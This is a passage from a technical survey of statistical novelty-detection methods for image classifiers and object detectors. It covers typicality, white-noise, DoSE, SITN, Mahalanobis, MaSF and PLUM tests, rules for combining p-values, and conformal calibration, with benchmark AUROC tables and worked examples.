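| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help only if the novel inputs' average of $-\log p$ differs from $H$, because $T$ approaches that difference as $M$ grows. Glow trained on CelebA comes close to having no such difference for CIFAR images. Its likelihoods for them peaked at nearly the same value as those for portraits, and $T$ was even smaller for CIFAR images than for held-out portraits. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as novel images, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150.

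A batch test also can't identify a single novel input among inliers. The same score works on single images, though less well. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.870 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the score's AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.914 for the one-sided likelihood test. A two-sided test has somewhat less power than a one-sided test against novel inputs with low likelihoods.

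### Evidence beyond the likelihood

The typicality test reduces an image to one number, so it misses any novel input with an ordinary value of that number. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme example of a vector $(a, b, a, b, \dots)$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 2$. In 3,072 dimensions its squared length is exactly 3,072, so its typicality score is zero, the lowest possible.

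Their white-noise test looks for such patterns. White noise is a sequence whose entries have variance 1 and no correlation with one another, which is a weaker condition than independence. To turn an inlier into white noise, they predict each pixel value from the ones before it, subtract the prediction, and rescale what remains. Novel images should leave more structure in these residuals because the model's predictions don't suit them. The novelty score is the Box–Pierce statistic from time-series analysis,

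$$Q_{BP} = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between residuals $l$ places apart.

If the residuals are independent noise, each $\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$ averages about $1/d$, so the statistic averages about the number of lags in the sum. Wang and colleagues use only lags that connect a pixel to those directly above it, because they expect unexplained image structure to appear there. Their maximum lag of 1,200 leaves twelve such lags, so for independent noise the statistic should average about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of 0.1 at one of these lags adds $3{,}072 \times 0.1^2 \approx 31$ to the statistic.

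With CIFAR-10 as inliers and a PixelCNN as the model, the white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.83 for SVHN and 0.97 for CelebA. A two-sided likelihood test on the same model scored 0.69 and 0.77. But with TinyImageNet as inliers and SVHN as novel images, the two-sided likelihood test did better, scoring 0.93 against 0.62 for the white-noise test.

Wang and colleagues also computed residuals with a linear model, which uses only the means and correlations of pixel values. This simpler version of the test had an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, higher than the deep model's. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a test can detect unfamiliar objects.

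They then took novel images from the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.60 for the linear version and 0.58 for the PixelCNN version, although a version that used the residuals of a VAE reached 0.84. In a harder experiment, they used an image generator to produce all the images. The novel images came from two classes, such as elephants and magpies, and the inliers were blends of the two. With VAEs, plain likelihood ranked above the white-noise test on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may be best to design a separate test for each problem.

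#### Several statistics from one model

Another approach is to take more numbers from the same model. If a flow maps an image $x$ to noise $z$, its log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\lvert\det J(x)\rvert,$$

where $p_Z$ is the density of the noise and the last term measures how much the flow stretches volume near $x$. Two images can have the same total but very different terms. This is why the typicality test does badly when Glow is trained on CelebA: *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that CIFAR-10 images and portraits have similar totals but separate clearly when one plots the two terms.

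The paper's method, DoSE, computes the total and both terms for every training image and estimates the distribution of each quantity. The score for a new image is the sum of the log densities of its three values, so unusually high and unusually low values both count as evidence of novelty. With CelebA as inliers and CIFAR-10 as novel images, this score achieved an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.634 for typicality. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a single boundary around the training values of all three quantities, achieved 0.949.

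Adding the log densities treats the three quantities as independent, even though one is the sum of the other two. The score therefore can't use the relation between them, which may partly explain why the joint boundary did better here.

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, pair typicality with Rao's score statistic, which measures how strongly the inputs would pull on the model's parameters if training continued on them:

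$$S = g^\top I^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and $I$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how much that gradient varies for data drawn from the model. Inverting $I$ is impractical for a large network, so the method uses only an estimate of the diagonal of $I$.

A Gaussian model with an adjustable mean shows why it is useful to combine the score statistic with typicality. In this model, $g$ is the sum of the inputs. An input at the origin has $g = 0$, so the score statistic misses it, but typicality detects it. Two inputs whose coordinates have the usual sizes but are all positive have ordinary lengths, so typicality misses them. The score statistic detects them because the squared length of their sum is about 10,000, when it should be about 6,100.

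Bergamin and colleagues combine the statistics by converting each to a p-value using held-out inliers and applying Fisher's method, which computes $-2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2)$. For inliers, this value follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom if the two p-values are independent. Two p-values of 0.06 then give a combined p-value of 0.024.

Combining typicality with the score statistic often helps, but a useless component can weaken the combination. With Fashion-MNIST as inliers and MNIST as novel images, one PixelCNN had AUROCs of 0.83 for typicality, 0.88 for the score statistic and 0.94 for both together. With one of the Glow models, typicality was no better than chance, at 0.48. The combination had an AUROC of 0.86, below the 0.91 of the score statistic alone. A second Glow, trained with a different optimiser to a similar likelihood, had a typicality AUROC of 0.70. These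 tests can therefore depend on details of training that don't show up in the average likelihood.

For a single input, both statistics in the Gaussian example depend only on the input's length. Neither would flag an input for having all 3,072 coordinates positive, even though this would happen by chance with probability $2^{-3072}$.

### Testing the noise behind an image

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) introduce SITN, a method that tests the coordinates of an image's noise vector. If the image comes from the training distribution, the vector's 3,072 coordinates should look like independent draws from $N(0,1)$. Standard goodness-of-fit tests need a sample of many values, and the coordinates provide one from a single image.

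The first step is to map the image to noise with a continuous normalising flow, a network that outputs a velocity for every point and time $t$. Following the velocities carries noise to images. In training, the network receives points $(1-t)Z + tX$ on the straight line between a noise vector $Z$ and a training image $X$, and learns to predict the direction $X - Z$. Following the velocities backwards turns any image into a noise vector $z$. With a perfect flow, these vectors follow a standard Gaussian if and only if the images come from the training distribution.

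The second step checks whether the coordinates have the right distribution. SITN sorts them as $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(d)}$ and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic,

$$S_{AD} = -d - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{2i-1}{d}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(d+1-i)})\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. It compares the share of coordinates below each value with the share that a normal distribution would put there, and gives extra weight to the tails. Its average is 1 for a true normal sample. For the input with only positive coordinates, it would be about 1,190.

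The Anderson–Darling statistic does not depend on the order of the coordinates, so the third step tests for correlations between them. A Fourier transform splits $z$ into frequencies and gives the power at each one. SITN divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean, a ratio known as the coefficient of variation. For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is about 1. Correlations concentrate the power in a few frequencies and raise the ratio. For the repeating sequence $(a, b, a, b, \dots)$, all the power falls on at most two frequencies, and the ratio is at least 39.

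The two statistics have different scales, so SITN converts each to its quantile among held-out inliers and uses the larger quantile as the score. An image that exceeds 97% of inliers on one statistic and 60% on the other scores 0.97. Each inlier has two chances to get a high quantile, so this score doesn't correspond to a p-value of 0.03. If the statistics are independent, $1 - 0.97^2 = 5.9\%$ of inliers score at least 0.97.

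SITN therefore splits the held-out inliers in half. It estimates the two quantile functions from the first half and uses the second to measure how often inliers reach each combined score. On CIFAR-10 test photographs, the false alarm rates were close to the chosen levels.

The theorem that accompanies this procedure is much weaker than the experiment. With $n$ held-out inliers and confidence $1-\delta$, it bounds the false alarm rate by

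$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}.$$

For the 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, with a target false alarm rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound on the false alarm rate is about 20%. The larger of its two error terms covers mistakes in the quantile functions from the first half. Those mistakes can't raise the false alarm rate, because the second half calibrates whatever score the first half produced. Without that term, the bound is about 7.7%, plus a small allowance for ties.

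#### Results

Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the earlier scores on the same flows. These are the AUROC figures:

| Inliers | Novel images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
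| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN had the highest AUROC on every pair except SVHN against CelebA, where all four scores were nearly perfect. Its lowest AUROC, 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, is too low for a useful detector.

On the same pair, DoSE scored 0.432 here but 0.976 in its original paper. The two experiments used different flows, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and how the images are prepared can also change the score greatly. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the portraits to the size of CIFAR images. They cite an earlier detector for which enlarging the CIFAR images, which blurred them, gave an AUROC of 0.999 on this pair, while shrinking the portraits instead gave 0.502.

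They also applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs, including blur, fog and compression. The average AUROC was 0.85 for SITN, 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. SITN did much better than DoSE on JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65), but worse on seven other corruptions, including reduced contrast (0.60 against 0.70) and Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1.00). SITN's Anderson–Darling statistic was more sensitive to brightness, and its spectral statistic to motion blur.

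The rule for combining them also mattered. When Bomatter and colleagues replaced the larger quantile with DoSE's sum of log densities, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.946 to 0.915.

### What SITN can miss

Standard Gaussian noise must have normal, uncorrelated coordinates, but other vectors can have them too. For example, suppose the 3,072 coordinates are divided into groups of three. The first two in each group are independent draws from $N(0,1)$. The third takes its magnitude from another independent $N(0,1)$ draw and is positive exactly when the first two have the same sign. Every coordinate is standard normal and every pair is independent, so both statistics look ordinary. Gaussian noise would follow this sign rule in all 1,024 groups with probability only $2^{-1024}$. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test can detect every form of dependence, and suggest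 adding other statistics.

Testing for many kinds of departure also reduces power against simple ones. Suppose novel images map to Gaussian noise with the wrong variance. Multiplying $z$ by a constant doesn't change the spectral ratio, so detection depends on the Anderson–Darling statistic. For an input with squared length 2,800 and coordinates that are otherwise normal, that statistic would be about 2.7, which roughly 4% of inliers exceed, whereas only 0.05% of inliers have a typicality score as high as this input's.

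The flow also leaves large patches of constant background visible in the noise vector, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Anderson–Darling statistic then flags these images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause. Calibration still keeps the overall false alarm rate near the chosen level, because it compares each image with inliers that went through the same flow and doesn't require their noise to be Gaussian. But photographs with plain backgrounds account for a disproportionate share of the false alarms, and they raise the threshold for all other images, which lowers the test's power.

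The experiments leave out CIFAR-100, which has been the hardest set of novel images for this family of tests. On single images, with CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, DoSE had an AUROC of 0.57, and the combined tests of Bergamin and colleagues scored below 0.6. The density that Järve and colleagues fitted to a classifier's inner features did far better on this pair.

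## Novelty as unusual activity inside the trained network

Almost all of the tests so far need a generative model of the images, trained in addition to the classifier. But the classifier already compresses each image's thousands of pixel values into features that respond to textures, shapes and parts of objects, and its last layer chooses a label from these features alone. If an input's features differ from those of the training images, nobody has measured how accurate the last layer is on them. Some researchers therefore test whether an input's features resemble those of inliers. They need no second network, and they can add the test to a classifier that someone else has trained.

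### Distance to the nearest class

The best-known score of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of features in one layer, $\hat\mu_c$ the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\hat\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, which all classes share. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

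$$M(x) = \min_c\,\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the spread of inliers in that direction. Suppose one class has mean zero and two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their scores are 1 and 16.

If the features of each class are Gaussian, the distance from an inlier to its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, the p-values of the two points are $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ and $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$. With several classes, an inlier may lie closer to another class's mean than to its own. This only lowers its score, so it can't make the chi-squared p-value produce too many false alarms.

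Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix give class probabilities of exactly the form that the classifier's last layer computes. But features that are far from Gaussian can give the same class probabilities, because reweighting the inputs by any function of their features leaves those probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues also found that picking the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as the original classifier. This supports the Gaussian model near the boundaries between classes, but a novelty test depends on how well the model fits the outer tails.

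The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For a layer with 2,048 features it has $2{,}048 \times 2{,}049/2 \approx 2.1$ million free entries, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors in them. Suppose the features really are Gaussian and the training set has 50,000 images in ten well-separated classes. New inliers would then have an average score of about 2,136 instead of the theoretical 2,048, and a chi-squared test at level 0.05 would flag about 40% of them. The threshold therefore has to come from held-out inliers rather than the chi-squared distribution.

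*Igeood* (2022) points out that the estimated matrix often has no inverse, so the method uses a pseudo-inverse. A pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the training features never varied, even though a deviation in such a direction would be strong evidence of novelty.

Lee and colleagues improved on the plain distance in two ways. They changed every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which in their experiments widened the gap between inliers and novel inputs. They also computed the score in several layers and added the results, with weights from a logistic regression. They tested a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with CIFAR-10 as inliers and house numbers as novel images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the plain distance in the last layer detected 54.5% of the house numbers, better than the classifier's confidence (32.5%) but worse than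 ODIN (86.6%). Using both additions raised the detection rate to 96.4%.

The logistic regression has to learn from examples of novel inputs, which a detector's builder may not have. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, by Haroush and colleagues, reports results for a version that learns its weights from adversarial examples instead. That version caught 75.8% of the house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as inliers and scenes from the LSUN collection as novel images, using adversarial examples lowered the detection rate from 90.9% to 56.6%.

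### Two rules for combining p-values

Haroush and colleagues avoid learned weights by turning the evidence from each layer into a p-value. All the layers are then on the same scale, and classical statistics offers rules for combining them. For $m$ p-values, Fisher's rule, which Bergamin and colleagues used to combine two statistics, compares $-2\sum_{i=1}^m \ln p_i$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. Simes's rule sorts the p-values as $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$ and reports

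$$\min_i \frac{m}{i}\,p_{(i)}.$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform for inliers, so is the result of either rule.

Suppose three layers give p-values of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10. Fisher's sum is 16.1, and a chi-squared variable with six degrees of freedom exceeds this with probability 0.013. Simes's rule takes the smallest of $3 \times 0.04$, $1.5 \times 0.08$ and $0.10$, which is 0.10. Three mildly surprising layers are therefore strong evidence of novelty under Fisher's rule but not under Simes's.

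Simes's rule does better than Fisher's when the evidence is concentrated in one p-value. If one of a hundred p-values is 0.0001 and the others are ordinary, Simes's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.01 or less. Fisher's rule would typically give about 0.2, because the small p-value raises Fisher's sum by only about 16, and the sum's standard deviation across inliers is 20.

### One p-value from a whole network

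If a network trained on both horses and dogs labels a horse as a dog, the null hypothesis that the input comes from one of the known classes is true, but the narrower hypothesis that it comes from the predicted class is false.

Haroush and colleagues test the any-class null by computing a p-value for every class and keeping the largest. For an inlier, the largest p-value is at least as big as the one for its true class, so the false alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$. However, the test misses a novel input that resembles any class closely enough.

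The predicted-class test needs only one p-value, but it uses the wrong reference images whenever the network misclassifies an inlier. If $a$ is the network's accuracy, Haroush and colleagues bound the false alarm rate by

$$\alpha a + (1-a).$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and an accuracy of $a = 0.95$, the bound is 9.75%. The proof assumes that correctly classified inliers are no more likely than others to have small p-values. Without that assumption, the bound is $\alpha + (1-a)$, or 10%. Either way, the bound for a network that is wrong 20% of the time can't be below 20%, however small $\alpha$ is. Flags on misclassified inliers may still be welcome, because the network's answers for them are wrong.

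Their detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), uses the predicted-class null. In an image network, each layer consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. MaSF reduces all of this to one p-value:

1. It takes the largest value in each channel's grid.
2. It ranks that value among those of the training images in the predicted class. Both unusually high and unusually low values give small p-values.
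3. It combines the channels of each layer with Simes's rule.
4. It combines the layers with Fisher's sum, then ranks the sum among those of held-out images of the predicted class.

Only the last step needs held-out images. Because the network has fitted its training images, new inliers tend to look slightly unusual in step 2, but the held-out inliers look equally unusual.

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on two networks, ResNet and DenseNet, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with three sets of novel images for each. They compared it with the Mahalanobis score, with ResFlow, which replaces the Gaussian by a learned flow, and with GRAM, which checks whether products of channel values stay within the range seen in training. These are the shares of novel images caught at a false alarm rate of 5%:

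| Score | Average of 18 comparisons | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| ResFlow | 89.6% | 48.9% |
| GRAM | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

Using many layers accounted for about a third of MaSF's power. The best version with a single layer near the end of the network caught 64.7% on average.

The choice of rules also mattered. Using Fisher's rule for both channels and layers caught 95.3%, as did using Simes's rule for both. Haroush and colleagues suggest that Simes's rule suits channels because either only a few carry the evidence or they are strongly correlated. Correlation looks more likely, because MaSF still caught 95.2% when it used a random tenth of the channels. If only a few channels carried the evidence, discarding 90% of all channels would usually have lost it.

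As in earlier work, Haroush and colleagues set the threshold for these comparisons on the test inliers and estimated the distributions from training images only, so the guarantee did not apply. They also ran the valid procedure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 800 held-out images per class for calibration and 200 to check the result. The inliers' p-values were close to uniform, and the detector lost almost no power.

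In the same framework, the Mahalanobis score's performance depends on how the covariance is estimated. Haroush and colleagues computed the distance in each layer, converted it to a p-value and combined the layers with Fisher's rule. This detected 86.7% of novel images on average, without pixel changes or examples of novel inputs. When each class had its own covariance matrix, the average fell to 74.2%, and the method detected no novel images in any of the three comparisons for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to give an invertible matrix for the 512 channels in that network's widest layers. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the average to 87.5%.

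MaSF is also fast to compute. On MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, its statistics took 11.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 28.7 for the Mahalanobis score and 393.6 for GRAM. The network itself took 12.4 milliseconds, so MaSF roughly doubles the total time unless it uses a subset of the channels. These measurements exclude the p-value lookup for MaSF and the pixel changes for Mahalanobis.

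Tests that combine many layers do worse on novel images that resemble the inliers. MaSF and GRAM were both worse than the classifier's confidence alone at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Haroush and colleagues suspect that the early layers respond to simple patterns that both datasets share, so including them adds noise to the sum. Giving the last layer more weight helped. But confidence alone failed on random noise, which the many-layer tests detected easily.

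### Layers that repeat one another

Consecutive layers of a network compute closely related things, so their p-values tend to be dependent. If three layers repeat the same p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value should still be 0.05, but Fisher's rule gives 0.006. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) finds that Fisher's rule also fails when the p-values belong to different inputs but are dependent because they come from the same calibration set.

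MaSF accounts for correlation between layers by ranking Fisher's sum among those of held-out inliers instead of using the chi-squared formula. If three layers always give the same p-value, 5% of inliers have a sum at least as large as the one from three copies of 0.05, so the final p-value is 0.05. This corrects the false alarm rate but not the loss of power. The sum of three identical terms has three times the variance of the sum of three independent ones, so a novel input has to shift it further to stand out. In DenseNet, even distant layers are correlated, and Haroush and colleagues attribute MaSF's weaker results there to this correlation.

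#### Evidence from nearest neighbours

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) combines p-values across layers with a rule that is valid however they depend on one another. In each layer, it finds the held-out images whose features are closest to the input's. It then tests whether the distances differ between classes, first with an analysis of variance across all the classes among these neighbours, then with a t-test for each pair of classes. It corrects for the number of tests, averages the p-values across layers and doubles the result. Vovk and Wang proved that this rule gives a valid p-value whenever the original p-values are valid.

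The method reverses the usual null hypothesis. It declines to answer by default and predicts a class only if the evidence for that class is significant. It therefore aims to control the error of answering when it should have declined, rather than the error of flagging an inlier.

The t-tests only show that the input is closer to one class than to another. An input far from every training image can pass them, and with enough neighbours even a slight difference in average distance becomes significant. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which rejects inputs that lie too far outside the predicted class's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the class's features. They report that the method rejects images from unfamiliar datasets while keeping its accuracy on inliers, and that attackers who know about the method have to make visible, meaningful changes to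 an image to get past it. Unlike MaSF, the method has to store the held-out features of every layer and search them for each new input.

#### Several scores, or several networks

These rules aren't limited to layers. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh and colleagues use them to combine entirely different scores, and they argue against just adding the scores. Suppose two scores are independent standard normal variables for inliers, and a novel input raises the average of one by 1 and lowers that of the other by 1. The sum has the same distribution as before, so a test on it at level 0.05 detects only 5% of these inputs. Simes's rule detects at least 17%, because one sufficiently high score is enough for it to flag an input. If the novel input raises both averages by 1, the sum does better, detecting 41% against about 32% for Simes's rule. The sum is therefore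 a good choice only when the scores are known to shift in the same direction.

Magesh and colleagues use a rule that Xue and colleagues identify as the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for any dependence between the scores by making Simes's thresholds stricter. For $K$ scores, it multiplies Simes's result by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$, which is 1.83 for three scores and 5.19 for a hundred. Magesh and colleagues adjust the thresholds further so that their false alarm guarantee holds for the particular calibration set in use, while MaSF's holds on average over possible calibration sets.

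The rules can disagree widely about the same evidence:

| Three p-values | Fisher | Simes | Simes, any dependence | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.001, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.67 |

Twice the average of the layers' p-values is a poor choice when only some layers show unusual activity, because ordinary p-values in two layers keep the average high even when the third layer's p-value is very small.

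Xue and colleagues apply Simes's rule, without the correction, to p-values from several pretrained networks. If one network's flag were enough to flag an input, ten independent networks at level 0.05 would flag 40% of inliers. Their proof assumes that the networks' scores are independent, which is doubtful for networks trained on similar images, so they measured the share of inliers that the method accepts. It did not fall below the target. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, with CIFAR-10 as inliers, the method missed 3.83% of novel images on average, compared with 11.07% for the best earlier method. With ImageNet as inliers, it missed 28.10%, compared with 38.47%. Some novel images were caught by only one network in the collection, so part of the gain comes from networks that learned different features.

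### Testing the objects in an image

An object detector has to make a separate decision about every box it draws. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), the source of the earlier giraffe and box-size examples, developed a feature test called PLUM for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the box covers an object of a known class.

PLUM averages the 2,048 features of the last general-purpose layer over the box, rescales the resulting vector to unit length and computes its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. To keep the covariance matrix invertible, it mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. It then sorts boxes into eight groups by size and by whether they touch the image edge, removes the remaining trend with size, and ranks each box only among reference boxes from its own group.

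Lee, Park and Kang tested PLUM on a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, trained either on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The novel objects came from two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. PLUM had AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.945 with the detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, and 0.951 and 0.975 with the one trained on BDD100K. In all four cases, it beat every compared method that uses no external model. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed between 14% and 44% of the novel objects.

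On PASCAL-VOC, the choice of layer and the grouping were each much more useful with the other. These are AUROCs averaged over the two sets of novel objects:

| Layer | All boxes ranked together | Boxes ranked within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Last general-purpose layer | 0.742 | 0.930 |
| Late layer built for the known classes | 0.585 | 0.650 |

Lee, Park and Kang argue that if a layer is trained only to separate the known classes, nothing in the training makes it keep the information that distinguishes an unknown object.

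Grouping also spreads the false alarms more evenly. On BDD100K at level 0.05, false alarm rates across groups ranged from 0% to 36.6% with a single ranking, and from 2.6% to 5.8% with PLUM. The formal guarantee requires reference boxes that are exchangeable with new ones, but PLUM takes them from the detector's own training images and treats boxes in the same image as independent. The measured rates therefore support its calibration better than the theorem does.

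Grouping can also discard evidence. With another detector, Deformable DETR, it lowered the AUROC on BDD100K from 0.958 to 0.944. About a third of the novel boxes touched the edge of the image, compared with 2.7% of the inliers. When all boxes were ranked together, touching the edge counted as a sign of novelty, but PLUM compares edge boxes only with one another.

Lee, Park and Kang applied the score to boxes that contained only background to check whether it responds to the objects. A score that depends only on the object should have an AUROC of 0.5 on these boxes. PLUM's AUROC was within 0.06 of 0.5 in three of the four cases, but it reached 0.735 with PASCAL-VOC as inliers and OpenImages as novel images. Some of PLUM's success on that pair therefore comes from differences between the two photograph collections rather than from unfamiliar objects.

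## Calibrating any novelty score with held-out data

Density models, flows and Gaussian fits to features are all approximations, so the p-values computed from their formulas contain errors too. In the earlier example with 2,048 features, the chi-squared formula flagged 40% of new inliers at level 0.05 even though the features really were Gaussian. The fourth view allows for errors in the model by using it only to rank inputs from ordinary to strange, and gets its error guarantee from held-out inliers. A bad model then reduces the test's power, but it can't raise the false alarm rate above the chosen level.

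This idea belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that give error guarantees for any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that conformal prediction intervals contain the true answer at the guaranteed rate even if the model fits extremely poorly and the sample is small, though the intervals get wider.

*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies the same idea to specialised language models. Its novelty score depends on how much dropout (randomly switching off a network's units) the model tolerates on a given input. The hypothesis is that the model tolerates more dropout on familiar inputs. If that is wrong, the test will miss novel inputs, but its false alarm rate will still be bounded.

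### The conformal p-value

The builder splits the inliers into a training set and a calibration set of size $n$, fits the novelty score on the training set alone, and computes the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the calibration inliers. A new input with score $S$ gets the conformal p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

For example, if 19 of 999 calibration inliers score at least as high as the input, its p-value is 20/1000 = 0.02.

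To see why this is valid, suppose the input is an inlier. The same fixed function produced all $n+1$ scores, so they are exchangeable: reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. When it is the $k$-th largest, $k-1$ calibration scores exceed it and $p = k/(n+1)$. Each of the $n+1$ possible p-values thus has probability $1/(n+1)$, which gives

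$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The result still holds when scores are tied. The argument works if ties are broken at random, and the formula never gives a smaller $p$ than random tie-breaking would, because it counts every tied calibration score.

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the input itself. Without them, an input that outscores the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, even though an inlier scores that high with probability $1/(n+1)$.

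The proof makes no assumption about the training distribution, the quality of the score or the size of $n$, but it requires the new inliers to be exchangeable with the calibration inliers. Exchangeability fails if conditions change after calibration.

Scores from the training inputs can't replace the calibration scores, because the model has already adapted to those inputs. For example, if the score is the distance to the nearest training image, every training image scores zero because it matches itself, while almost every new inlier scores above zero. A test that ranked new inliers among the training images would therefore flag nearly all of them.

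Leaving each image out of its own comparison would fix that case, but fitted models also match their training data more closely than new data in less obvious ways. In the example with 2,048 Gaussian features, new inliers tend to score higher than training images, so ranking them among the training images would do no better than the chi-squared formula. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the guarantee relies on the split to make calibration and test scores comparable.

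### What one calibration set guarantees

The probability in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inliers. A deployed test uses only one calibration set, so its false alarm rate may be above or below $\alpha$.

At level 0.05 with $n = 999$, the test flags every input that scores above the 50th largest calibration score. The realised false alarm rate is the share of all inliers that score above that value. Each calibration score has a corresponding share of inliers that score at least as high. If the scores are continuous and the calibration inliers are independent, these 999 shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The realised rate is the 50th smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution.

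Across calibration sets of this size, the false alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About 8% of these sets give a rate above 6%. With only 99 calibration inliers, about 9% of sets give a rate above 8%.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses this distribution to choose a stricter cut-off for the p-value, so that the realised false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. These are the cut-offs for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$:

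| Calibration inliers | Realised rate at cut-off 0.05 | Standard deviation | Cut-off for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9,500) | 0.002 | 0.047 |

A builder with 99 calibration inliers has to run the test at the 2% level to be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. With 9,999 inliers, the level can be close to 5%.

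This protects a single level chosen in advance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, by Bates, Candès and colleagues, constructs p-values that protect all levels at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, these calibration-conditional p-values satisfy

$$\Pr(p \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

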